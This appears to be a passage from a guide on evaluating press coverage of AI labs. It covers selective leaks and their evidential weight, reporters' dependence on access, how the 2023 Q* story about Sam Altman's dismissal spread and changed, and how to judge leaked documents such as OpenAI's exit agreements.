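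Labs also have less need than the White House to plant information. The White House often can't discuss a classified programme openly, but a chief executive who wants to defend a product decision can usually publish a post. Anonymity is more useful to a lab's leaders in the situations where governance crises arise, such as a dispute with a partner, a negotiation over shares or the removal of a colleague, because a named statement would create legal or financial trouble.

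### Three true facts out of ten

Once readers have identified a source's likely motive, they have to decide how much to discount the information. A small calculation shows how much a selective leak can mislead.

Suppose one party to a dispute holds ten facts. Each fact has a 0.7 probability of favouring the party if its case is good, and a 0.3 probability if its case is bad. The party gives a reporter three favourable facts, and the reporter confirms all three.

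A naive reader treats the three facts as drawn at random. Each is 0.7/0.3 times as probable if the case is good than if it is not, so the likelihood ratio for all three is (0.7/0.3)³, which means that together they are about 12.7 times as probable if the case is good. A reader who started out undecided would now be about 93 percent sure that it is.

But the party chose the three, so the reader has learned only that at least three of the ten facts were favourable. The probability of that is 0.998 if the case is good and 0.617 if it is bad, because even a party with a bad case will usually find three helpful facts among ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.998/0.617, or about 1.6, so the undecided reader should be only about 62 percent sure that the case is good.

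The ratio depends mostly on how many facts the party had to choose from. If it held only three facts and released them all, 12.7 would be correct. If it chose three from five, the ratio is 5.1, and if it chose them from twenty, the ratio is about 1.04, which is almost no evidence. An executive with years of email to search can nearly always find three damaging messages about a colleague.

Outsiders seldom know how much material a leaker had to choose from. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that disclosures convey less when the audience can't verify how much the sender saw or whether anything is missing. Good evidence partly makes up for this, particularly when some possible facts are much more likely under one account of events than another. Suppose each file has a 0.3 probability of containing a signed order to skip a safety test if an accusation is true, and a 0.001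 probability if it is false. Finding such an order in one randomly chosen file gives a likelihood ratio of 300. If the accuser searched ten files to find one, the ratio is still about 98. So one fact that would hardly ever exist if the accusation were false is stronger evidence than a long list of unflattering anecdotes.

People allow for selection, but not enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender saw a set of signals about a hidden number and could show some of them to a receiver, who had to guess it. Senders gained from high guesses. They could show up to one signal or up to three, from a pool that was either no larger than that limit or contained 10 or 50. One version matched the example above. Senders mostly picked their most favourable signals. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but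 their guesses were too high in every version, even though they knew the size of the pool, which newspaper readers usually don't.

A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", did not fit the theory. When the hidden number was low, they held back the high signals that would have misled the other player. Some lab insiders are presumably like this too, so a reader who assumes that every source shares only what serves their own interests will sometimes discount leaks too much.

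### When the other side says nothing

Selective disclosure does less harm when both sides do it. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, describe an earlier result by the economists Froeb and Kobayashi about a jury that naively treats the evidence it hears as a random sample. If both litigants produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. Similarly, if one party releases three favourable facts from the pool of ten and its opponent releases three unfavourable ones, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the reader's initial belief doesn't change.

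Giving both sides equal space can still mislead readers. In an example from Cao and Sun, one fifth of the observations have the value 9 and four fifths have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only nines and the other only fours. If the audience sees equal numbers of each, it estimates the average as 6.5. It gets the right answer only if it can also see that nines are scarce. An article with two anecdotes from a chief executive's critics and two from supporters can mislead in the same way if the critics had only two to offer and the supporters had fifty.

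Often only one side talks. In November 2023, Altman's advisers pressed his case with reporters while the directors said very little. One school of thought holds that such silence should count against the silent party. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning, which economists call the unravelling principle, in 1981. If several labs each have a safety score they can prove, the lab with the best score publishes it. Readers then assume that the others have lower scores, so the best of the remaining labs gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst lab has any reason to stay silent.

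By the same logic, a party's own disclosures can count against it. If the party with ten facts released only three when it could have released more, a strict reader would infer that the other seven were unfavourable. The likelihood ratio would then be (0.3/0.7)⁴, or about 0.034, roughly 30 to 1 against the party. In practice, though, the reporter may have had room for only three.

How much an opponent's silence means depends on whether the opponent was free to speak. Suppose the first party has released its three favourable facts and the opponent would release three unfavourable ones if it had them and nothing prevented it. Let *s* be the probability that the opponent would stay silent whatever it knew, for instance on a lawyer's advice. The likelihood ratio in favour of the party that talked is then

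(0.383 + 0.616*s*) / (0.0016 + 0.616*s*).

The probability that the pool contains fewer than three unfavourable facts is 0.383 if the talking party's case is good and 0.0016 if it is bad. In both cases, the probability that each side has at least three facts to release is 0.616.

| Probability that the opponent would stay silent whatever it knew | Likelihood ratio for the party that talked |
|---|---|
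| 0 | about 240 |
| 10 percent | 7.0 |
| 50 percent | 2.2 |
| 100 percent | 1.6 |

If the opponent was definitely free to speak, its silence is close to decisive. Even a 10 percent chance that the silence has an innocent explanation makes it much weaker evidence, and at 50 percent it adds very little to the three selected facts. The exact figures depend on the invented probabilities, but the steep drop at the top of the table occurs because a party with a bad case and complete freedom to hide it would almost never face an opponent with nothing to say.

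People at a lab often have innocent reasons for withholding details. Legal advice, confidentiality agreements or secrecy laws may keep them from speaking. They may also be protecting someone's privacy, since the best example of misconduct may involve an employee who complained in confidence and could be identified from the details. OpenAI's directors stayed silent about their reasons for removing Altman even though, by DeepLearning.AI's account, Murati had helped to document his conduct before the vote.

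Silence is more informative when a party breaks it selectively. A lab that has refused for years to comment on any personnel matter reveals little by refusing again. But if its chief executive answers nine accusations in detail and doesn't address the tenth, legal caution is a less convincing explanation, unless the tenth is the one before a court. It also helps to consider whether replying would have been difficult or harmful. If a company could disprove a claim by publishing a single dated record without exposing anyone, and it has published similar records when they helped it, readers have some reason to think this record would not help.

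## Asking what the reporter depends on: access and beat reporting

Leaked information reaches the public through reporters, who may need the same sources again. Source dependence is the degree to which a reporter's future work depends on the goodwill of the people they cover. It gives reporters a reason to go easy on those people, but researchers have found it much easier to document this pressure than to show that it changed a story.

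### How a beat creates dependence

A beat is a subject or institution that a reporter covers continuously, such as a government department, the courts or the AI industry. Beat reporters deal with the same people for years. At a lab, these are usually a few press officers, some executives and any employees willing to risk talking. The reporter learns which sources exaggerate, and the sources learn whether the reporter keeps promises. Both sides have more to lose from ending the relationship the longer it lasts.

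Companies can bargain with exclusives because an interview is worth more to a newspaper if no rival has it, and the company decides who gets it. Roush (2013), in *Access is one of the biz media’s problems*, quoted the columnist Brett Arends on a television presenter whose job depended on getting top executives onto her show. Arends thought she had to implicitly promise them an easy interview.

A business reporter who writes a negative article may also lose access to executives and even to answers to simple questions, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2022). Its example was Virginia's largest electricity utility, which had declined to talk to some reporters. Politicians also restrict access. In a survey of investigative reporters that Poynter described in 2025, 42 percent said a political or administrative leader had excluded them from a briefing at least once, and 27 percent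 said political pressure had made them hesitate over certain stories. The second figure is closer to evidence of an effect on coverage, but it concerns politicians, not companies.

A source can exploit access without threatening anyone. Matthew Herper, then at Forbes, interviewed Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive of Theranos, a blood-testing company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in Talking Biz News, that she had lied to him about the technology. The rushed interview changed how he saw the story and left him little time to write it. He reported that her business partners were confident in her but left out the many warning signs they had raised. An executive who becomes available an hour before the deadline may be hoping to influence the story in the same way.

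### Officials, subsidies and the range of debate

Much of the theory about reporters and their sources comes from political news. For *Reporters and Officials* (1973), Leon Sigal classified the sources in a sample of front-page stories from the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1949 and 1969. About three-quarters were American or foreign officials, and more than half the information came through routine channels such as press conferences and press releases. The sociologist Herbert Gans observed two television networks and two news magazines for *Deciding What's News* (1979). He compared the relationship between sources and journalists to a dance in which either can lead, but sources usually do. Powerful sources have an advantage because they can supply suitable material reliably and on time.

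Oscar Gandy described this advantage in economic terms in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). He called press releases, briefings and ready-made quotations "information subsidies" because the source pays part of the cost of producing the news, so a busy newsroom uses more of the source's material. If a lab publishes a safety report with charts and a short summary, and offers interviews with the researchers who wrote it, a reporter can turn that into an article in an afternoon. A dissenting employee who will only talk by phone at night, and has no documents to show, may take the same reporter two weeks. Subsidies can benefit the source even when the information is old. Kenneth Ahern, who co-wrote the study of companies in merger talks, told The University Record that even stale news can sharply raise a share's short-term returns if it gets wide publicity.

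In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, Bennett asked how reliance on officials affects the range of opinion in the news. His "indexing hypothesis" is that coverage spans roughly the range of views in the government's own debate, whatever the public thinks. He tested it on the New York Times's coverage, from 1983 to 1986, of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Coders used summaries of the articles to rate how far the newspaper's opinion pages and members of Congress agreed with the administration. Over 17 periods, criticism on the opinion pages rose and fell with criticism in Congress.

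That evidence covers one newspaper and one policy, and reporters do sometimes look further. During the US crisis with Libya in 1985 and 1986, the Times seems to have turned to foreign sources for views that American officials were not offering. But if indexing applies to AI labs, the amount of criticism in the press depends more on whether powerful people disagree than on how serious a problem is. A dangerous practice that every executive and investor supported would get little critical coverage until, for example, two directors fell out over it. An official who sees no critical stories about a lab therefore can't conclude that nothing is wrong there.

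### The financial press before 2008

Dean Starkman, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, made the best-known case that access can cause the press to miss a major story. In CJR's *Power Problem* (2009), he asked whether nine leading business news outlets had warned the public about abusive mortgage lenders and the Wall Street firms that financed them. He and his colleagues searched a news database for the names of important firms together with terms such as "predatory lending", and asked the outlets to submit their best work from January 2000 to June 2007. They read 2,000 stories, according to Vora's *The Backstory* (2009). Their published list had 730 entries, while the Journal alone published 220,000 stories in those years.

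The comparison between 730 and 220,000 is not very informative, because the larger number covers every subject the Journal wrote about, and the smaller one includes background items and some flattering profiles as well as warnings. The timing of the stories is better evidence. Starkman found that the toughest investigations appeared between 2000 and 2003. From 2004 to 2006, the outlets mostly warned consumers about a housing bubble and risky types of mortgage, and seldom investigated the lenders. Meanwhile, lending to borrowers with poor credit grew from $200 billion in 2002 to $600 billion in 2006.

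Reporters could have found the story without interviewing a chief executive. Michael Hudson investigated Citigroup's high-cost lending in 2003 for a small magazine, *Southern Exposure*, while working full-time for a newspaper in Roanoke, Virginia. He interviewed more than 150 people, including borrowers, lawyers and former employees. Two years later he and Scott Reckard exposed the lender Ameriquest in the *Los Angeles Times*, using court documents and interviews with customers and former employees.

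Starkman's explanation applies even to honest reporters. In CJR's *The great story* (2014), he argued that access stories are quicker to produce and rarely cause disputes, which suits newsrooms that need a steady supply of articles. He told ProMarket that if a television network most wants interviews with the heads of big financial firms, a competent and well-meaning journalist will try to get them.

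Starkman's evidence shows that hard-hitting coverage declined, but it can't establish that access caused the decline. He did not compare reporters who depended heavily on bank executives with reporters who did not. At about the same time, newspapers were running short of money and federal regulators stopped confronting lenders, which Starkman listed as the first explanation. Indexing would predict the same decline, since reporters had fewer official disputes to cover once regulators withdrew.

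Other business journalists rejected Starkman's account. Chris Roush wrote that they had been "waving the red flag for several years". Starkman replied that too many of Roush's examples dated from 2007, when warnings came too late to help. Both men set out their views in *Bad News*, a book of essays reviewed in Columbia Magazine.

### The trade between reporter and source

The finance scholars Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales modelled a reporter's dependence on a company as a trade in *The Bubble and the Media* (2003). The company gives the reporter private information, and in return the reporter presents the company's news favourably. If the company dislikes the coverage, it can give its next exclusive to a competing reporter. The trade suits the reporter as long as the benefit of the exclusives outweighs the harm that slanted stories do to the reporter's reputation.

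A critical story about a lab is riskier for a beat reporter than for a magazine writer who plans to write about the lab only once and has no future exclusives to lose. Suppose the beat reporter gets one exclusive a month from the lab, expects to cover it for three more years, and sees a one-in-five risk that the story would end the supply for good. The expected loss is 36 × 0.2, or 7.2 exclusives. If other sources could replace half of those, the expected loss falls to 3.6.

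Dyck and Zingales tested how press coverage of company earnings affects share prices. American companies often announce two profit figures, one that follows standard accounting rules and another, usually more flattering, that leaves out some costs. Share prices responded more strongly to whichever figure the press emphasised, and the effect was larger when few analysts followed the company. A company therefore has good reason to try to influence which figure reporters emphasise. The study is weaker evidence that reporters slant stories to keep their access, because a reporter close to a deadline might simply follow the press release.

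In *Meet the press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists about their sources, incentives and coverage decisions, and interviewed 18. Roush (2018), in *Biz journalists want to write exclusive stories, not just disseminate*, reports that more than 70 percent of the respondents worked for eight large organisations, including the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Reuters. The table gives some of the answers, taken from LeCompte's *How Financial Journalists Work*.

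| What the journalists said | Share |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is very important in how their employers judge them | 94% |
| Holding companies accountable is very important to them personally | 83% |
| Exclusive content is very important in how their employers judge them | 79% |
| They are very likely to deal with a company's press office when covering it | 75% |
| They are very likely to use private contacts with its management | 63% |
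| They are very likely to hear from its press office after a negative article | 53% |
| They are very likely to lose access to its management after a negative article | 22% |

The last figure, 22 percent, is the share of journalists who consider a loss of access very likely. It doesn't measure how many have lost access or how often critical stories lead to that loss. A call from the press office may also just be a request to correct a mistake.

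The survey can't show how often the fear of losing access changed a story, because it asked about consequences and did not examine articles. PJ Media (2018) quoted an early abstract that described "substantial" incentives for a "quid pro quo", such as positive spin in exchange for access. The abstract published in 2022 says that journalists often face negative consequences for unfavourable articles, which is closer to what the survey measured. Call and colleagues emailed 4,590 journalists, and only about one in ten answered. LeCompte warns that those who answered may be unusually scrupulous.

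### Access, licensing and ownership in AI coverage

Karen Hao's experience with OpenAI is an example of a lab withdrawing access. In August 2019 Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, spent three days at the company's office and interviewed its leaders. She also talked to current and former employees and to outside experts. Her February 2020 article described a company becoming secretive and competitive while still professing openness. By her account, OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years.

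The refusal did not stop her reporting. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, although the company did not cooperate. Any effect on other reporters, who could see what had happened to her, would be much harder to detect. A reporter who loses access to executives also has to rely more on former employees and dissenters, and may come to need their goodwill instead.

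Since 2023, many publishers have had financial ties to the AI companies they cover. AP agreed in July 2023 to license part of its archive to OpenAI. The Financial Times, News Corp (which owns the Wall Street Journal), The Atlantic and Condé Nast (which owns The New Yorker) all signed deals with OpenAI in 2024. The New York Times has the opposite interest, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023.

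European newspapers have covered the banks that lent them money more favourably, particularly when the newspaper or the bank was in financial trouble. Publishers' licensing deals with AI companies may influence coverage in a similar way, but this is still only a suspicion. The New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's highly critical investigation of Sam Altman almost two years after its owner made a deal with OpenAI. This is evidence against the idea that a deal prevents critical coverage altogether, but not against subtler effects, such as an editor deciding not to assign a story. Because publishers signed on different dates, researchers could compare how each outlet's coverage changed after its deal with coverage over the same period at outlets without one.

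In 2026 OpenAI went further and bought TBPN, a technology talk show. According to a summary of the contract's terms on editorial independence, reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, TBPN keeps control of its programming, guests and schedule, and OpenAI promises not to influence which topics it covers. But TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political and public affairs work, and thezvi considered its independence dead for that reason. Even if OpenAI gives no instructions, presenters can still guess what it would like.

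Tuck School of Business' *Do Investors Use the Media to Hurt Their Competitors?* describes research by Mark DesJardine, Wei Shi and Xin Cheng, who found that a media company's reporting changes depending on who its shareholders are. Nobody has shown this for TBPN, and a test would be difficult. Peter Wildeford, a critic of OpenAI, remarked that the show had never been particularly critical, so friendly episodes after the purchase would prove little. Anton Leicht, another commentator, doubted that OpenAI would gain much, because buying a sympathetic outlet damages the credibility that made it useful. Viewers at least know who owns TBPN, but they rarely know what an independent reporter has agreed with a source.

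### What access gives readers

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan for a chip venture that would need five to seven trillion dollars. Farrow and Marantz, quoted by thezvi, report that many OpenAI employees first learned of the plan from that article. A reporter relying on documents and former staff would probably have found out much later. Li (2015), in *The Hidden Face of the Media*, analysed 296,497 Wall Street Journal articles and found that experienced and reputable reporters relied more on direct access to management and outside experts, and that their stories revealed more about companies' future earnings.

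Access can produce damaging material too. Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on "existential safety", meaning the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. A company representative asked what they meant and said it was "not, like, a thing". The quotation made OpenAI seem to have abandoned the subject. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" replied that the company's alignment team was among its largest research programmes. The representative's remark is better evidence of how the company talked to reporters than of what its researchers were doing.

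A source with a strong interest in a story can also serve the public. Hermitage, an investment fund that owned shares in Russian companies, lobbied the international press to expose firms that abused their shareholders, and stood to make money from the exposure. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) found that the lobbying increased coverage in British and American newspapers, and that this coverage made companies more likely to reverse the abuses.

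Competition between outlets limits what any one source can control. A chief executive can cut off one reporter, but a rival newspaper may be talking to a director, an investor or a competing lab. In November 2023, for example, the technology journalist Kara Swisher was in contact with Altman's side, while other reporters had other sources. Reading several outlets can partly offset each reporter's dependence on particular sources, provided the outlets rely on different people.

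Beat reporting also helps dissenters. An engineer who wants to disclose a failed safety test needs a reporter who understands the result and has protected earlier sources. A reporter who has covered the lab for years is more likely to fit that description than a newcomer, even if that reporter also has lunch with the chief executive.

### Signs to look for in a story

Readers can't observe the relationship between a reporter and a source, but it sometimes leaves traces in the text.

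| What a reader might notice | What it may mean | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The story describes private scenes from one person's point of view | That person, or somebody close, talked to the reporter | Others described the same scene, or the person kept notes |
| One participant in a bitter dispute is never criticised | The reporter needs that participant | The critics had no evidence against them |
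| The story gives one side's motives as fact and the other's as allegations | The reporter has accepted one side's account | Documents support that side |
| An exclusive profile appears just before a product launch or share sale | The company offered access when it would help most | The launch made the profile newsworthy |
| The only criticism is that the company may fall behind its rivals | The reporter has adopted the industry's own view of what matters | The story is meant for investors |
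| Nobody outside the company's leadership speaks | The reporter relied on access that the company arranged | Other people refused to talk |

Point of view helps identify a story's sources, but it doesn't show whose side the story takes. Farrow and Marantz describe how Altman, in the days after his dismissal, interrupted his "war room" at six each evening for a round of Negronis. They quote what he remembers saying, so he is clearly a source for the scene, but their article is one of the most critical ever written about him. A missing point of view can be just as informative. If a story takes readers inside the chief executive's house but describes the board only from the outside, the directors probably did not talk, and the story's explanation of their actions may have come from their opponents.

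A reporter's earlier work is often a better guide than a single article to how much they depend on a lab for access. A reporter who has published things the lab disliked and still gets to talk to its executives probably has enough standing or enough other sources to survive a quarrel. If ten stories in a row contain exclusive news from the lab and nothing its leaders would have wanted to keep quiet, a reader should look for an account by someone with different sources before relying on the next one.

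## Tracing repeated reports back to their first source

Independently sourced accounts can be hard to find, because most outlets that carry a big story repeat someone else's reporting. In circular reporting, several reports look independent but go back to one source. Ten articles that rely on the same insider provide little more evidence than the first.

### Four steps

1. List every outlet that carries the claim, and copy out the claim in each outlet's own words.
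2. Follow each citation back until you reach a report that cites no other outlet.
3. Note what each report adds, such as a new source, a document or a reply from the company. Many add nothing.
4. Group the reports that could share a source, and count each group once until you have a reason to split it.

Following the citations usually shows that most of the reports repeat earlier ones. Phrases such as "reportedly" and "according to media reports" mark a borrowed claim. Newspapers also republish whole articles from news agencies, so the same text can appear on dozens of sites under different headlines.

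Grouping reports by source takes more judgement, because two outlets can each cite "a person familiar with the matter" and mean the same person. When a second outlet writes that it has "confirmed" a story, its reporter has probably spoken to someone, but readers seldom learn whether it was someone new. A reporter chasing a rival's exclusive calls the people most likely to know, and one of them may be the person who talked to the rival. An insider who wants a story to spread also has good reason to call two newspapers.

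Two insiders may not be much better than one, because both may be repeating the same colleague. If an engineer misunderstands a complaint to the board and mentions it to two people, each of them can honestly pass the mistake to a different newspaper. OpenAI's directors faced the same problem in 2023, since Sutskever got much of the evidence he sent them from Murati.

Sources are more likely to be independent if they could have learned of the event in different ways, as an engineer and a director might. Independence is also more likely if each report has details the other lacks, or if the reports disagree on small points, as witnesses usually do. Two accounts that share an unusual phrase probably have a common origin.

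According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* corroborates virtually everything in *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's book about Altman. But an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, also titled *Empire of AI*, notes that the two writers relied on similar sources. Their agreement is good evidence that both accurately reported what people told them, but weaker evidence that those people were right.

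### Who reported the Q* story

One of the most widely repeated explanations for Altman's dismissal appeared in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), published late on 22 November, the day OpenAI announced his return. Two people familiar with the matter said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery involved an algorithm called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which one of the two said could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at the level of grade-school students.

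Reuters disclosed that it had not seen the letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and had received no reply from the staff who had supposedly written the letter. Its sources described the letter as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances.

The Information, a technology news site, published its own article about Q* at about the same time. In *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, Palazzolo later called that article "a tad more circumspect" than the Reuters article.

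The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) included two denials, one anonymous and one from the company. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that the board had never received the reported letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Lindsey Held Bolton, an OpenAI spokesperson, disputed only the claim that Murati had confirmed the story to employees. A reader who remembered only that "OpenAI denied it" would be attributing the anonymous person's statement to the company. A company spokesperson did later tell The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions.

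A week after the original story, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who said that the directors had received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. One of them may also have been The Verge's source, so these denials may have come from two unnamed people rather than three.

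Pixel Envy's blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* noted that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two, but what each source could know matters more than the count. Reuters said one of its sources was not authorised to speak for the company, which suggests an employee. An employee might know that colleagues had written a letter without knowing whether the directors read it or whether it changed their votes. People close to the directors were better placed to know both, and they had little obvious reason to hide a safety warning that would have helped justify an unpopular decision.

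### Comparing versions of an article

Reuters changed its article as the story spread, and copies on other sites preserve some of the versions. News agencies routinely update stories as they learn more, so a change alone is not an admission of error.

NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, published what seems to be the earliest of the three versions below and noted that its staff had edited only the headline. The Jerusalem Post's copy must be later, because it includes a reply that OpenAI gave "after the story was published". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, published a longer and apparently even later version.

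| Subject | Reuters at NDTV | Reuters in The Jerusalem Post | Reuters in The Express Tribune |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role of the letter and the algorithm | "a catalyst that caused" the dismissal | "a key development ahead of" it | "key developments before" it |
| What one source said about Murati's message to staff | She said a letter about Q* had "precipitated the board's actions" | She mentioned Q* and said someone had sent the board a letter | OpenAI acknowledged Q* and a letter to the board in an internal message |
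| OpenAI's reply | Declined to comment | Murati told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy | Murati's message alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy |

The claim that the letter caused the dismissal became the much weaker claim that the letter preceded it. The account of Murati's message also changed. In the first version, she told employees why the board acted. In later versions, she told them only that a letter existed or, if OpenAI was right, that journalists were about to report on one.

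If OpenAI's account is right, the apparent confirmation may have been circular. According to the Express Tribune copy, the company sent the message after Reuters contacted it. Murati may have been warning employees about the coming story, and a source may then have told Reuters that she had acknowledged the letter was real. In that case, Reuters' own inquiry would have prompted the apparent confirmation. The text of the message would show whether she confirmed anything.

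Readers can look for earlier versions in syndicated copies like these, or in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Web addresses can also help, because many sites generate them from the first headline and never change them. The Malaysian newspaper The Star published the Reuters story under a mild headline, but the page's address still contains the words "precipitated by letter". The most useful details to compare are the verbs that express cause, the descriptions of the sources and the replies from people the story criticises.

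Some outlets label changes to their stories. Bloomberg added "(Correct)" to the headline of a column by Olson (2025), *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) gave the time of its update, which included The Verge's denial and said it was unclear whether the letter existed. The Express Tribune copy doesn't explain how its wording differs from that of earlier copies. Reuters may still have issued a correction note, since a newspaper may drop one when it republishes an agency's story.

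### How the claim changed as it spread

Many of the articles that followed had no new source for the letter, and some altered the claim. Hetzner (2023) credited Reuters in the Fortune article *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* and wrote cautiously that the discovery "may have contributed" to the dismissal. Two days later, another Fortune article (2023) stated as fact that OpenAI had acknowledged Q* in an internal email, a claim Reuters had attributed to one unnamed person. ForkLog's *OpenAI board warned of a ‘breakthrough’ ahead of Sam Altman’s ouster* attributed the message to the board, which would have made it an admission by the people who dismissed Altman.

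The explanation for the dismissal also became simpler. TweakTown's *OpenAI made huge breakthrough before ousting Sam Altman* said Q* was "behind the firing". The Armenian site NEWS.am wrote that, according to Reuters, the board dismissed Altman precisely because he had not told it about the discovery. None of the three versions in the table makes that claim.

A denial can also become broader when another outlet repeats it. The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* reported that a source had told The Verge "no such letter exists", but the source had said only that the board never received one. The Peak also credited the letter to both Reuters and The Information, which makes it look as though two newsrooms had found it. A reader would need to check The Information's article for its own source before counting the two reports separately.

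The claim then reached court. Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024), filed in an early lawsuit against OpenAI, cited Reuters for both Q* and the letter. It also alleged that the dismissal was due in part to a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It made this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know first-hand, and the supporting sentence referred to "news reports". When Reuters covered the lawsuit, it noted that it had been the first to report on Q* and the researchers' warnings. A reader could easily have taken the complaint for fresh evidence, although its account of Q* came from the press.

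### What later evidence supports

The story claimed that Q* existed and that it helped cause the dismissal, but the evidence for the two claims is very different.

Q* almost certainly existed, though none of the evidence here shows that it threatened humanity. The Information had reported on it, and two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on it, though they doubted that it was an alarming breakthrough. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week after his return, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation, since he could have dismissed an invented story. That is a reasonable reading, because people don't usually call a fabrication a leak. In July 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), Reuters reported that the project was now called "Strawberry". This was new reporting,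 but it came from the same agency as before, and the Axios article isn't a separate confirmation because it relays the Reuters report.

The evidence that Q* led to the dismissal is weak. Researchers would have had to write the letter, the directors would have had to receive it, and it would have had to influence their decision. Nobody has established even the first of these, and no copy of the letter has become public.

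The official review of the dismissal also suggests that Q* was not the cause. In May 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* reported the new board as saying that the decision had not arisen from concerns about the pace of AI development. The new directors had reason to play down any such concern, since they were defending a company that Altman was running again. Former directors maintained that safety worries had made his removal necessary, which could be true even if the letter never existed.

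The testimony of 2025 and 2026 is better evidence because it comes from people who took part in the decision. In his deposition of October 2025, Sutskever said he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors had left in quick succession, which explains the timing without any discovery. At the 2026 trial he confirmed writing a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", as Fortune reported. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that her account resembled Murati's.

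"No one single cause" is consistent with a letter having been one minor reason among many, which is roughly what Reuters's sources described. But the reasons Sutskever and Toner gave concerned Altman's conduct, not a scientific discovery. Sutskever, a senior researcher, sent the directors a damning memo before the dismissal, and the story of the letter might have started when a vague account of that memo merged with real excitement about Q*. This is a guess, and nothing on the public record connects the memo to that story.

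### Why the first version lasts

Capital Brief's *Letter about AI 'breakthrough' prompted ousting of Altman* still presents the letter as the reason for the dismissal, as Reuters first did. Readers can also keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less when the messages supplied another cause.

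Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of this effect, with 6,527 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, false information still had a small influence after it was corrected (a correlation of about 0.05). Corrections worked less well when the original claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it repeatedly, or when the correction was delayed.

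The Q* story had a credible source and was repeated many times, and the directors had given no detailed reason for the dismissal that could replace it. Participants in these experiments at least saw a correction, but someone who read the Reuters article on the first evening and never went back would not have known that its wording had changed from "caused" to "before". An official who uses a breaking story in a briefing should therefore save a dated copy and check the current version before citing it again.

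## Judging leaked documents

No reporter had seen the researchers' letter about Q*, so readers could not tell what it contained or even whether it existed. A leaked document removes some of that doubt. Its wording doesn't change as people repeat it, it usually has a date, and reporters can ask its author whether it is genuine. But the leaker chose that document over others, and its author wrote it for a purpose.

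### How much of the document readers get

Some reports reproduce a whole document, while others rely on a source's memory of it. The table starts with the strongest evidence.

| What the report offers | What readers can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | The wording, the date and any qualifications | That the text is genuine, and that related documents would not change its meaning |
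| Quoted excerpts | The quoted words | Also that the missing passages would not change the meaning |
| A summary of a document the reporter has "seen" | Whether the summary fits later evidence | Also that the reporter read enough of it and understood it |
| A source's description of a document | Very little until somebody produces it | Also that the document exists and the source has read it |

This order can mislead if one source is much more careful than another. A reporter who summarises a whole file fairly may serve readers better than a website that publishes only the file's worst page.

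The kind of document also matters. A contract's text is often what readers want to know because it has legal effects, which an executive's message explaining a decision usually lacks.

Authenticity is often the easiest question to answer, because people usually respond when their words leak. An executive who apologises for a memo's tone, or complains that a reporter quoted it out of context, has confirmed that it is real. Completeness is harder to judge, but readers can look for ellipses in the quotations, mentions of unpublished attachments and signs that the message was a reply. Court discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents, sometimes supplies the missing material much later.

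Readers also need to know who received the document. Someone writing to persuade will emphasise whatever helps their case, as Ilya Sutskever presumably did in his memo to OpenAI's board. A chief executive writing to the whole company knows any employee could forward the message to a reporter, and may have written its frankest lines partly for the public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, wrote that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke it could lose all their vested equity.

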